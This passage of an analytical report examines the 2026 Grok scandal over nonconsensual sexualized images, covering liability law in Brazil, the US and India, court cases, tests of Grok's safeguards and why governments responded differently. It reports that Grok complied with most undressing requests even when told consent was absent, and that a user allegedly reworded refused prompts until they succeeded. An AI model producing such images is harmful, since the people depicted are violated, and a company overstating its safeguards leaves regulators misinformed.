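The agencies also wrote as if X had created Grok, although xAI developed it. Valente made the argument more carefully, distinguishing the people who request images, the AI that creates them and the network that spreads them. She thought each stage could carry its own responsibility. With Grok, companies in one group controlled both creation and distribution. "You can't even say it's third-party content, because Grok is co-creating," she told Dias.

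### Brazil's Supreme Court ruling

The agencies had a fallback argument in case a court decided that X was only an intermediary. Article 19 of the Marco Civil made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held the article partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to constitutional rights.

The court imposed a special duty of care on platforms to prevent the mass circulation of posts that constitute especially serious crimes, including sexual crimes against children and crimes against women because of their sex. A platform that systematically fails in this duty can owe damages even if no judge or victim has asked it to remove a particular post. One illegal post does not prove a systemic failure, but thousands of similar pictures from a single built-in tool might. The agencies therefore asked X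 to show that it had not failed in this way.

X objected that the ruling was still open to appeal. It said it already removed harmful content, and that requiring it to prove compliance with the new duty assumed the court would not change the ruling. This was a fair procedural point in early 2026, but it did not address the co-author argument, which would remove X's immunity even under the old law.

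Curzi thought the appeal mattered little in this case. Brazilian law already made platforms liable if they failed to remove intimate content promptly after a complaint, and CSAM was already illegal. But the older rule on intimate content applies to nudity and sexual acts. It may not cover an edit that only puts someone in a bikini, so X's objection could still matter for those pictures.

### Three ways to make the same picture

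Suppose a man has an ordinary photograph of a woman he knows and wants a fake nude picture of her. He could make the picture with another company's app and upload it to X. He could tag Grok under her post, and the Grok account would publish the result. Or he could make it in the Grok app and show it to nobody.

American platforms rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". India's equivalent is section 79. These are the likely results, although courts have not tested most of them on Grok:

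| How he makes the picture | Section 230 (United States) | Section 79 (India) |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's app, then an upload to X | Protects X from most civil claims | Protects X if it exercises due diligence and removes the picture in time |
| A public request to Grok | Unsettled: X Corp has a better argument than xAI | Probably protects neither company, though X Corp could claim to be only a host |
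| A private request in the Grok app | Probably does not protect xAI, but fewer claims apply | Probably does not protect xAI, but fewer offences apply |

**The uploaded picture.** Section 230 suits this case best, since it presumes that a user posts content and a platform hosts it, as The Regulatory Review noted in *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026). But its protection does not cover violations of federal criminal law, including the laws on child abuse material, as Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, explained in Hendrix's *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (2026). Turning a photograph of a real child into such material has been a federal crime for about 30 years. The Take It Down Act also requires X to remove the woman's picture within 48 hours of her request, and India requires faster removal.

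When Grok posts the picture, the question under American law is whether the company is also an "information content provider". Section 230 uses that term for anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) covers a case in which a court applied those words to a data broker. A company can therefore lose its protection even if the user contributed too. In practice, this is close to Brazil's co-author argument.

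*Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) reported that when the scandal began, American courts had not decided whether a generative model creates content or only hosts it. The most relevant ruling since then came in *Bouck v. Meta*, in which investors alleged that Meta had knowingly taken part in a share-price fraud that scammers advertised on Facebook. In March a federal judge in California found a factual dispute over whether Meta's AI tools had materially contributed to the advertisements, according to *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026). Meta therefore could not use Section 230 to end the case at that stage.

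*Bouck* is a weak precedent. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge later dismissed the case because federal securities law overrode the investors' claims. In another case that March, a court did accept Meta's Section 230 defence, because those plaintiffs had focused on how its algorithms spread the advertisements rather than who wrote them.

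Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, think *Bouck* was wrong about AI. They argue that the tool is neutral because its output depends on what the user types and it works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. This is more persuasive for advertisements than for Grok. A fraudulent advertiser supplies the fraud, and the AI may only improve the wording. In the nude picture, the woman's photograph was lawful and the man supplied only an instruction. Grok supplied the naked body, which makes the picture unlawful.

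Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a member of Congress, does not think it protects AI companies in such cases, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. But Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would probably extend the protection as far as they could. Recent rulings point the other way, at least early in a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

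X Corp has a better defence under American law than xAI. It can argue that xAI, as a separate company, is "another information content provider" and that X only hosted the Grok account's posts. A plaintiff would answer that X Corp built the account into its network and encouraged people to use it. The plaintiff could also sue over Grok's design instead of its posts. The January class action *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026) describes Grok as a product that itself undresses women. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that on 28 September a California judge refused to pause the women's case against xAI or move it to Texas. That ruling did not concern authorship.

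The company has a weaker defence under Indian law. Section 79 gives intermediaries immunity for third-party information, and one of the main ways to qualify requires that the intermediary not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify its contents. Grok modifies the photograph and then posts it. The other way is for services that only provide access to a system carrying other people's information. X Corp could claim to provide only that access for xAI's account, but xAI could hardly make the same claim for itself.

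Indian courts have disagreed about how much a platform's own involvement matters. In *Amazon v. Amway* (2020), the Delhi High Court held that section 79 does not distinguish between active and passive intermediaries. In *Google v. DRS Logistics* (2023), it held that Google could lose section 79 protection for its advertising programme because it took an active part in the programme. Grok's editing is closer to the Google case and arguably involves the platform more, since Google's advertisers wrote their own text.

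When the picture is made in the private app, no social network is involved, so xAI cannot claim to be hosting someone's post. The company would have to argue that a picture it generated and delivered to the man was information he had provided, which seems hard under either country's law.

The woman's main problem is finding a legal claim that covers what happened. She would struggle to sue for publication because only the man has seen the picture, and she may never learn it exists. India's obscenity offence punishes publishing or transmitting material, so a prosecutor would have to treat xAI's delivery of the picture to the man as a transmission. Creating the picture would itself be an offence if it showed a child.

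Private images also weaken the idea that only the user matters, because the company may be the only other party that can detect the abuse. One plaintiff in a class action against xAI alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at age 11. He also traded the images, so his case was not purely private. She says xAI reported him but submitted only the original photograph, and did not respond when the police asked for the generated images, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

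### Minnesota's law and xAI's free speech claim

Minnesota's law regulates the tool, so it applies regardless of who counts as the image's author. Since 1 August 2026, it has barred companies from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original image did not. A company can violate the law even if nobody shares the image.

xAI sued just before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the constitutional right to free speech. In doing so, it described Grok's output as "images and videos that users create". The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) turned this description against the company: if users create the images, any speech is theirs, and xAI has no free speech right of its own at stake. The state also argued that the harm to a woman's dignity occurs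 when Grok makes the picture, not only when someone shares it.

xAI's position is not necessarily contradictory, because American law sometimes lets a company challenge a broad statute on behalf of other people. xAI gave satirical pictures of politicians as an example of speech the law would block. But the company does face a trade-off. Calling the pictures its own speech would strengthen its constitutional claim and weaken its claim to Section 230.

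On 4 September, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. His order, quoted by Klasfeld (2026) in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, refers to supplying AI tools "to users who create such images". That wording supports xAI's view that users make the pictures, although Frank ruled against the company. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

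### xAI's lawsuit against a Grok user

On 14 July xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors, in a federal court in Texas. The company alleges that he broke its terms of service by using Grok to create child sexual abuse material. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) called the case one of the first of its kind.

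xAI says that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and that Grok refused his requests. He then allegedly kept rewording them until he got sexually explicit versions of ordinary photographs. As The Next Web pointed out in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), xAI does not deny that Grok can make such material. Its argument is that a determined user defeated the safeguards. Harwood had not publicly responded when the suit was reported, and the criminal charges against him are separate.

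The allegations make this a much easier case for xAI than one over the January images would be. Someone who uses false names and works around repeated refusals is more responsible for the result than someone whose first blunt request succeeds. Most of the requests that researchers collected in January were blunt, so a victory over Harwood would do little to settle who was responsible for those images.

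xAI wants damages from Harwood and a permanent ban on his use of its services. It also relies on an indemnity clause in its terms of service, under which he would have to pay for lawsuits that his alleged victims bring against xAI. The clause binds only xAI and its user, so it cannot stop a victim from suing the company. xAI would need the clause only if such lawsuits could cost it money, and Harwood is unlikely to be able to cover a large award.

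In the complaint, xAI cited its enforcement record for 2026, saying it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. A month later, Minnesota's lawyers cited roughly the same figures as proof of how much illegal material people were making with Grok. They also noted that SpaceX had set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from lawsuits, including those over Grok's images.

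## Whether the responses changed what Grok would do

Grok's public account on X made far fewer sexualized images after mid-January 2026. But people could still get such images from the Grok app and the chat function inside X after 20 January, the date X gave Brazil for a worldwide block.

Whether X complied depends on what a government wanted from it. X could remove sexual images that Grok had already posted, prevent Grok from making new ones, or prove to a regulator that it had done either. It could do one without the others, for example by deleting existing images while Grok kept making new ones. Indian officials mostly reported removals, whereas Brazil's February order demanded proof that Grok had stopped making such images.

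### Tests after X's announcements

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok in two rounds for *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February. CBS News ran its own test for *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026). Offlimits, a Dutch organization that works on online sexual abuse, tested Grok while suing X and xAI, according to Jahangir's *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026). In June, Wired reviewed images and videos that users had made with Grok, and International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarized the findings.

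| Date (2026) | Tester | Location | Version of Grok | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | Reuters | United States and Britain | Chatbot | 55 | 45 sexualized images |
| 26 January | CBS News | Britain, and Belgium and the United States by VPN | Free app, and chat function in X for verified users | Not given | Complied on both |
| 27–28 January | Reuters | United States and Britain | Chatbot | 43 | 29 sexualized images |
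| 9 March | Offlimits | Not given | Not given | Not given | At least one sexualized video |
| June | Wired | Not given | Public links on Grok's website | Hundreds of links reviewed | Dozens led to sexualized material |

The Reuters reporters, six men and three women, gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another. All of them had consented, but they told Grok that the people shown had not. Grok complied with 82% of the requests in the first round and 67% (29 of 43) in the second. With so few attempts, the drop could be chance, and the companies did not answer when Reuters asked whether they had changed anything between rounds. Dias gives 29 of 43 as the result for both rounds, but the full Reuters text in the Irish Examiner shows that it covers only the second.

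In the Reuters test, the reporters told Grok that there was no consent, so X and xAI cannot excuse the results by pointing out that Grok has no way to check whether a stranger has consented. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases where Grok produced the requested picture, the reporters had also warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or near-identical request, so refusing was technically possible. Grok described a request as inappropriate only seven times. Other times it returned an error message, did not respond or produced a picture of someone else, and it is hard to know how many of those failures were due to safeguards.

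Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so its results concern the milder pictures that many laws do not clearly cover. The results also do not show whether Grok treated women and men alike. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* suggested that Grok treated them differently, and reported that the safeguards stopped the more obvious requests but not more inventive ones.

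CBS News used a photograph of one of its reporters, with the reporter's consent. Grok's output stated that it could not tell who was in the picture or whether they had agreed, and justified the edit as fiction. The test shows that such edits were possible on 26 January, as Brazil's data protection agency had found earlier that month, but not how often Grok would make them. The Belgian and American results are weaker evidence than the British one because they relied on a VPN, which only imitates a user's location.

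### The claim of a worldwide block

X's promise of 14 January concerned the public Grok account, and there is fairly good evidence that the account's behavior changed. About half of the images that AI Forensics collected around New Year showed people in minimal attire, but on 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

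The drop in AI Forensics' sample began before X's announcement, which is consistent with the companies' statement to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that xAI had started blocking such requests to the public account on 8 January. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the people still using the tool wanted different pictures. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before X limited the feature to subscribers and virtually all of them afterwards.

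X Brasil claimed much more in its letter of 27 January, writing that measures in place since 20 January would "globally block the ability of all users" to make nonconsensual images of real people, whether through Grok or the Grok account on X. CBS News had obtained an edit the day before the letter, and Reuters began its second round the day X Brasil sent it.

The claim was wrong, at least for pictures of people in revealing clothing. CBS News also succeeded with the chat function inside X, so X could not convincingly reply that the letter covered only Grok on X and not the separate app. The CBS reporter's consent is not a convincing defense either, because Grok could not confirm it.

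The companies also gave inconsistent dates. They told Canada's commissioner that the safeguards had reached the app, the website and the chat function by 14 January, but xAI told the Dutch court that the date was 20 January. The later date is more plausible, since The Washington Times (2026) noted on 15 January that several reports suggested the restrictions were not yet working. However, the tests show that even 20 January was too early.

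### What Grok still made in the spring and summer

Wired's June review is harder to interpret than the January tests. Wired found explicit images and videos of famous women and a politician, some of which people had shared on X within the previous few days. But Grok's website hides when an image was made, so some of the material may have been old. The review also could not measure how often Grok refused requests, because it covered only what users had succeeded in making and chosen to share.

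Social Media Today concluded that xAI seemed to have restricted access to the image tools rather than improved the safeguards. Researchers who spoke to Wired partly disagreed. They thought the filters added since January had reduced the undressing of real people, and they saw fewer such pictures on X. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about stricter moderation, which supports the researchers' view, since a paywall alone would not have affected people who were already paying. By June, Grok had probably become harder to misuse in this way, but its safeguards were still weaker than those of its main competitors. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked Wired's test requests, while Gemini refused one and fulfilled another.

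No one appears to have published a comparable test from the second half of 2026. In its November reply to the Oregon and Virginia lawsuits, quoted by Harrison Dupré, the company gave no figures on how well its safeguards worked.

### Removals against the estimated total

X removed or blocked very few items compared with the 3 million sexualized images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated. Indian officials reported about 3,500 blocked items, and X Brasil reported 5,300 removed posts:

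- 3,500 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.12%
- 5,300 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.18%

These figures can't be read as the share of the abuse that X removed, because the estimate is worldwide and the removals may be national. If 5% of the images involved people in India, for example, the relevant total would be 150,000, and 3,500 removals would be 2.3% of it, about twenty times the first figure. Nobody knows the real percentage. If X Brasil's 5,300 posts were a worldwide count, they would cover the same area as the estimate, but the comparison would still have other problems.

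X's counts may include requests and whole threads as well as images, and X had less reason to remove pictures people had requested of themselves. Users may also have deleted posts that X never counted.

The 5,300 posts that X reported removing were probably a minority of Brazil's images. If they were half, Brazil would have had only about 10,600 images, or 0.35% of the world total. That seems too low for a large country whose language was the third most common in posts mentioning Grok. The figures do not show the exact share that X removed.

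### What counted as proof

In March X Corp told Canada's privacy commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner pointed out that the company had not given the original total, so nobody could tell how many violations remained. If the starting point was the peak in early January, when Grok was making roughly 270,000 sexualized images a day by the highest estimate, half would still be about 135,000 a day. xAI gave no figures for its app and website.

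The Amsterdam District Court was the first European court to order the maker of an AI image generator to stop producing nonconsensual sexual images. Offlimits had decided that regulators were moving too slowly, and it sued with a victims' fund after sending the companies a formal notice on 4 February. On 9 March the companies wrote to Offlimits categorically denying that Grok could still make such material. That same day, Offlimits used a single photograph to generate a sexualized video of a real person, and Grok did not check for consent. (Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) describes this as a courtroom demonstration, but the hearing took place three days later.)

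A single video is weak evidence of how often Grok's safeguards failed, but it was enough in court because the companies had claimed that such images were impossible, and one example raised reasonable doubt about that. xAI also argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be punished for what malicious users did. This is reasonable for any filter, but the judges noted that it was hard to reconcile with the company's claim that Grok could no longer make child abuse material.

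On 26 March the court ordered xAI to stop making sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and X to stop offering Grok while it made such images. The penalty for breaching the order was €100,000 a day for each defendant. The judges held that xAI controlled Grok and was therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, even if users were also liable. They did not need to decide who was the author of a Grok image.

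The order covers pictures of people who live in the Netherlands, wherever the user is. It therefore applies when a user in London edits a Dutch woman's photograph, which blocking Grok in the Netherlands would not prevent. Karlijn Han, a lawyer for Offlimits, told Jahangir that the companies would have to stop offering the function everywhere. xAI had ten working days to explain in writing how it had complied. Wired's review in June did not look separately at images of people living in the Netherlands, so it does not show whether the order worked.

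### Which pressure worked

X and xAI changed Grok several times, usually soon after several governments had acted.

| Change | Date (2026) | Official steps shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Public account limited to subscribers and, by xAI's account, blocked from making sexualized deepfakes | 8 January | French referral and Indian notice (2 January), Malaysian notice (3 January), Ofcom's demand (5 January) |
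| Restrictions announced for all users of the public account | 14 January | Indonesian and Malaysian blocks (10 and 11 January), Ofcom's formal investigation (12 January) |
| Worldwide block, by the companies' account | 20 January | Canadian investigation (15 January), Philippine block (16 January) |
| Grok's Imagine section closed to nonpaying users | By 19 March | Brazilian order (11 February), Dutch hearing (12 March) |

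Japan's request of 9 January came too late to cause the first restrictions, and the Philippine block came too late to cause those of 14 January. Many of the earlier steps fell within a few days of each other, so their timing does not show which of them mattered. The companies had also started their crisis procedure on 28 December, before any government acted, and may already have been working on some of the changes.

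Differences between countries would be better evidence that a government's response changed Grok. If Grok had become stricter in India but not in Britain, the Indian notice would be the likely reason. But X made its main changes worldwide and did not list the countries where it geoblocked images. CBS News got the same result in all three locations it tested.

Outside pressure as a whole probably made a difference, because X had a commercial reason to leave Grok alone. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. Yet X restricted the feature two days later. The first official steps did not stop the images at once. Genevieve Oh still found thousands an hour on 5 and 6 January, after France, India and Malaysia had acted.

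In *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, DiResta and Szóka (2026) credit Musk's concessions to the combination of foreign regulators and sustained public outrage, and not to American law enforcement. They were not sure how far he had given way. In PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford also said that xAI seemed to be adding safeguards gradually "in response to regulatory and public pressure". Both explanations are plausible, but neither draws on evidence from inside the companies. Meanwhile, the US State Department was applying pressure in the opposite direction, warning Britain that "nothing is off the table when it comes to free speech."

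No change in how Grok worked can be traced to a single government's act. The Dutch lawsuit may have prompted the March restriction, which came within a week of the hearing, but Brazil's order and several investigations were also under way. Removals are easier to trace to a cause. The Indian notice probably caused some of them, and the material that Wired found disappeared soon after the magazine asked about it.

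## Why the responses differed

Legal powers explain much of the difference between Japan's request, India's notice and Indonesia's block. They don't explain all of it, because some authorities, especially in Brazil and the United States, had stronger powers than they used. Commentators have also pointed to fear of American retaliation, earlier disputes with X, domestic politics and famous victims. Eleven cases can't prove any of these explanations, though they do rule out the simplest versions of some.

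### First acts compared

The table counts days from 31 December 2025, when the Grok account's output jumped. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) starts the main period on 29 December. Using that date would add two days to every count but not change the order.

| Country or body | Legal basis | First official act | Days | Penalty or sanction available |
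|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Information Technology Act and IT Rules | Notice to X | 2 | Loss of immunity in court, then prosecution |
| France | Criminal law and Digital Services Act | Referral to prosecutors | 2 | Criminal penalties |
| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act | Notice to X Corp and xAI | 3 | Prosecution, access block |
| Britain | Online Safety Act | Ofcom's demand for an explanation | 5 | Fine of up to 10% of revenue, court-ordered block |
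| European Union | Digital Services Act | Order to keep documents | 8 | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Request to X's subsidiary | 9 | None |
| Indonesia | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Access block | 10 | Access block |
| California | Decency and child abuse material laws | Investigation of xAI | 14 | Lawsuit |
| Canada | Federal privacy law | Investigation extended to xAI | 15 | None without a court |
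| Philippines | Cybercrime Prevention Act | Access block | 16 | Access block, prosecution |
| Brazil | Data protection, consumer and children's laws | Joint recommendation | 20 | Fines, lawsuit |

Brazil's count is the most debatable. Its data protection agency began testing Grok on day 9, and X wrote to the Ministry of Justice on day 19, probably in reply to an earlier inquiry.

The governments that responded fastest, India, France and Malaysia, started with letters or a referral, which officials can prepare quickly and on little evidence. Indonesia took longer but started with a harsher measure, a block.

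Each explanation for these differences implies a pattern across countries. Some rest on what officials said, while others are inferences by commentators.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Each authority uses its strongest tool | Partly officials' own words |
| Harm covered by the law | Authorities with similar laws respond alike | Officials' own words |
| Fear of the United States | Governments that depend on Washington act mildly | Inference, although the American threats are on record |
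| Past conflict with X | Governments that have fought X act harder | Inference |
| X's users and staff | Governments with leverage over X rely on letters, others on blocks | Inference |
| Domestic politics | Complaints from the governing side bring stronger action | Mostly inference |
| Prominent victims | Countries with famous victims act sooner or harder | Inference |

### Legal powers

Japan fits the first explanation well. The Cabinet Office made a request under the AI Promotion Act, which let it do little more. Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation, about the strongest step he could take alone, and complained that he could not issue orders or fines. According to a Reuters summary in Carrier Management (2026), Germany's media minister, Wolfram Weimer, warned of the "industrialisation of sexual harassment" but called on the European Commission, which had the relevant powers,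 to act.

Japan and Britain are both rich democracies and close American allies, but X responded faster to Britain. It replied within four days to the British regulator, Ofcom, which could set a deadline, open a statutory investigation and threaten a large fine. It had still not replied to Japan's Cabinet Office after a week. The difference in powers probably explains much of this, but those powers were political choices. Japan's government had left penalties out of its AI law to attract developers, whereas Britain's Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act after years of argument about protecting children. Despite Britain's stronger powers, neither country had penalized X over Grok by early December.

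The United States is the worst fit. DiResta and Szóka explain that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could have accused X of deceiving users by promising "zero tolerance" of child abuse material. The FTC had recently settled a similar case against Aylo, Pornhub's parent company, but it does not appear to have brought one over Grok.

Britain also did not use its strongest tool, blocking X, even though Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, promised Ofcom the government's "full support" if it decided to do so (The Independent, *JD Vance backs UK over ‘unacceptable’ sexualised AI images on X*). Ofcom would have needed a judge's approval, and Griffiths (2026) told the House of Lords committee that a court-led process could not be "particularly speedy". Ofcom also cannot obtain a block solely because a foreign company refuses to pay a fine. Kendall had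 said the investigation "must not take months and months" (Crowell & Moring, *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*), but Ofcom is independent, so she could not make it hurry.

This explanation works better if it is based on who had to agree before an authority could act. Officials in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines could have internet providers block Grok without going to court, and they did. India is an exception. Its government had ordered providers to block 25 streaming services over obscene content in July 2025, but it did not block Grok.

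### Indonesia and Brazil

Past conflict with X does not explain why Brazil's first response was milder than Indonesia's. Brazil's Supreme Court had shut down X in the country in 2024, but Brazil's first public step over Grok was a recommendation, issued ten days after Indonesia had blocked the chatbot.

Brazil's 2024 suspension of X has limited relevance because it came from a court that X had defied, and no Brazilian court was involved over Grok. In Indonesia, a ministry could decide alone. It also had a separate complaint about how Grok operated there. Jahangir reported that Indonesia had made formal registration as an electronic system provider a condition of restoring access.

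That still does not explain why Brazil's data protection agency chose a recommendation when it could have issued an order on its own. It may have preferred to act jointly with prosecutors and the consumer authority, but this is an inference, since none of the three seems to have explained the choice publicly.

Fear of American retaliation may be another reason. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, threatened Britain with sanctions if it banned X, citing the American dispute with Brazil as a model. In a post quoted by LBC, she wrote that the dispute had led to "tariffs, visa revocations, and sanctions". The American measures were largely a response to the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, though the US government also objected to Brazilian orders against American platforms. In December 2025 it lifted its sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes,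 the judge who had suspended X, so Brazil had recently improved relations to protect. But no Brazilian official is known to have given this as a reason, and two of the agencies issued a binding order against X only weeks later.

Elsewhere, past conflict mattered mainly because some authorities already had a case open. French prosecutors, the European Commission and Canada's privacy commissioner could all extend existing investigations of X, which is usually easier than opening new ones. The Philippines had no comparable dispute with X and still blocked Grok, so a harsh response did not require past conflict.

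### Indecency, consent, personal data and product safety

Authorities described the harm in different ways. India and Malaysia relied mainly on laws against obscene or indecent content. In *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban*, Andrews reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited possible breaches of the state's decency and child abuse material laws, and that Canada's commissioner described explicit deepfakes as a risk to people's "fundamental right to privacy". Brazil's consumer authority treated Grok as an unsafe product. The EU's later ban on nudification tools depends on whether the person shown gave explicit consent.

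These descriptions do not predict how severe a response was. The data protection authorities of Italy, Canada and Brazil took much the same view, that undressing people with AI could seriously violate their privacy, but Italy's issued a warning, Canada's investigated, and Brazil's eventually issued an order. Italy's authority may have shown restraint because Ireland's regulator usually leads on X under EU privacy law. But India and Malaysia also responded differently to the same kind of harm.

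The type of law affects which pictures an authority can act on. Jess Asato, the British lawmaker suing xAI, does not need to show that the pictures of her are obscene. JURIST reports that she relies partly on the UK's data protection rules on lawful processing, sensitive data and data protection by design. She holds xAI responsible for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok, as well as for the images it published. That argument can cover a picture edited to show someone in a bikini, which obscenity laws often do not cover.

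Officials' statements are good evidence of the legal case they wanted to make but weaker evidence of their motives, because officials have to describe a harm that the chosen law covers. A government's response can also depend on which agency acts. In the Philippines, the cybercrime centre treated Grok as a matter of cybercrime and had it blocked, while the privacy commission later signed an international statement that treated such images as a misuse of personal data.

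### American pressure

By 10 January Luna had threatened legislation to sanction both Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and Britain "as a whole". Three days later Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, warned that "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned X. Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk's X* says the department was reportedly considering stopping British officials from travelling to the United States. Eastern Eye, citing the Telegraph, reported that American officials were also planning to question or even subpoena Ofcom staff who made the trip.

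Some threats were more serious than others. DisinfoWatch's *US Rep. Luna threatens US sanctions if UK "bans X"* notes that Luna was acting alone, that her proposal had made no concrete progress, and that Britain had not decided on a ban. The administration also had no single position. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said Vice President JD Vance had agreed with him that the manipulated images were "entirely unacceptable". Only Lammy's account is public, and he had an interest in reporting a sympathetic reply, but his account is hard to reconcile with Rogers's warning that Britain was trying to suppress political views it disliked.

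Britain did not visibly back down. Ofcom opened its formal investigation on 12 January, after Luna's threat, and Britain's data regulator opened two more on 3 February, after Rogers's. Kendall told Parliament that the government was exercising its "sovereign power". Britain never blocked X, but X's restrictions of 14 January had already weakened the case for a block. American pressure may have made ministers less willing to seek one, but the timing cannot show this.

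Canadian ministers responded cautiously in January. The artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, posted a general statement on X about protecting women and children that did not mention Grok, X or Musk. In *Why Canada's Reaction to the Grok Scandal Is So Muted*, Van Rythoven attributed the ministers' caution to Canada's dependence on the United States for trade and security. Van Rythoven thought that politicians' reliance on X for publicity also mattered, and that the opposition Conservatives were afraid of alienating Musk's supporters.

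Canada's privacy commissioner nevertheless extended his investigation to xAI on 15 January and found in June that the companies had broken the law. He is independent of the ministers Van Rythoven was describing, and Ofcom is likewise independent of British ministers. Fear of retaliation from Washington may therefore explain politicians' statements better than regulators' actions. This is an inference, because Canadian ministers did not say they were afraid of retaliation.

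The European Commission is harder to assess because it both enforces the Digital Services Act and conducts trade talks with the United States. The American government had considered retaliating against nine European companies after the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, according to Van Rythoven. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's court challenge to that fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The department accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the EU was ready to defend the fine and that the case would not change its relations with Washington.

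The fine is separate from the Grok investigation, but a ruling against the Commission could make further penalties harder to impose. Vergnolle argues that if the EU cannot enforce its rules in a case involving child abuse images, it will struggle even more with disputed harms such as disinformation. The Commission has not yet reached a decision on Grok, but that is weak evidence that the American pressure worked, because its previous case against X took two years.

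The Philippines is the clearest counterexample to the idea that fear of Washington held governments back, because it relies on a defence treaty with the United States and still blocked Grok. Blocking a chatbot was less provocative than banning all of X, the step Luna and Rogers had warned Britain against. No similar public threat to the three Southeast Asian governments seems to have been reported. Japan's mild request is consistent with fear of Washington, but the country's weak AI law is enough to explain it.

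### Malaysia and India

Malaysia and India each sent X a notice about indecent content within three days of the surge, and both found the company's replies inadequate. Their responses diverged on the weekend of 10 and 11 January, when Malaysia blocked Grok while Indian officials reported that X had removed content and accepted its mistake.

Sinha attributed India's mild tone partly to caution towards the Trump administration. India also had reason to be careful because many of its exports to the United States faced 50% tariffs and the two governments were negotiating over trade. But Sinha was comparing India's tone with its more aggressive past, not with Malaysia's response, and Malaysia also had American trade to protect. India's first letter was also forceful enough to threaten X's immunity.

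X's presence in the two countries is a more convincing explanation. India was a large market where the company employed a compliance officer police could reach. Malaysia had less leverage. X had told the Malaysian regulator that it had fewer than eight million users in the country, the threshold for needing a licence. Blocking a service is more attractive to a government when its letters have little force. Shareef's *What Indonesia and Malaysia's Grok ban teaches Small States* draws lessons from the speed of the blocks for smaller countries trying to govern AI platforms run from far outside their borders.

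Japan complicates this explanation. Industry estimates usually rank it as X's second-largest market after the United States, and X has a subsidiary there, yet the company was slow to answer the government. Officials can use a company's local users and staff as leverage only if the law allows it. French prosecutors could search X's Paris office, for example, whereas Japan's Cabinet Office could only write to the subsidiary in Tokyo.

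India may also not have gone beyond notices because X had given officials removal figures to announce by that weekend. X's replies to Malaysia had offered little of that kind. This is also an inference, but it closely fits the order of events and assumes no hidden motive.

### Domestic politics and prominent victims

Complaints from the governing side in Brazil did not lead to more forceful action than an opposition complaint did in India. Brazil's presidential communications office and the governing Workers' Party both complained, but the first public result was a non-binding recommendation. In India, the ministry sent its notice the day after an opposition lawmaker, Priyanka Chaturvedi, complained. The Indian government risked little politically by agreeing with her, because few voters of any party were likely to defend strangers who undressed women with AI.

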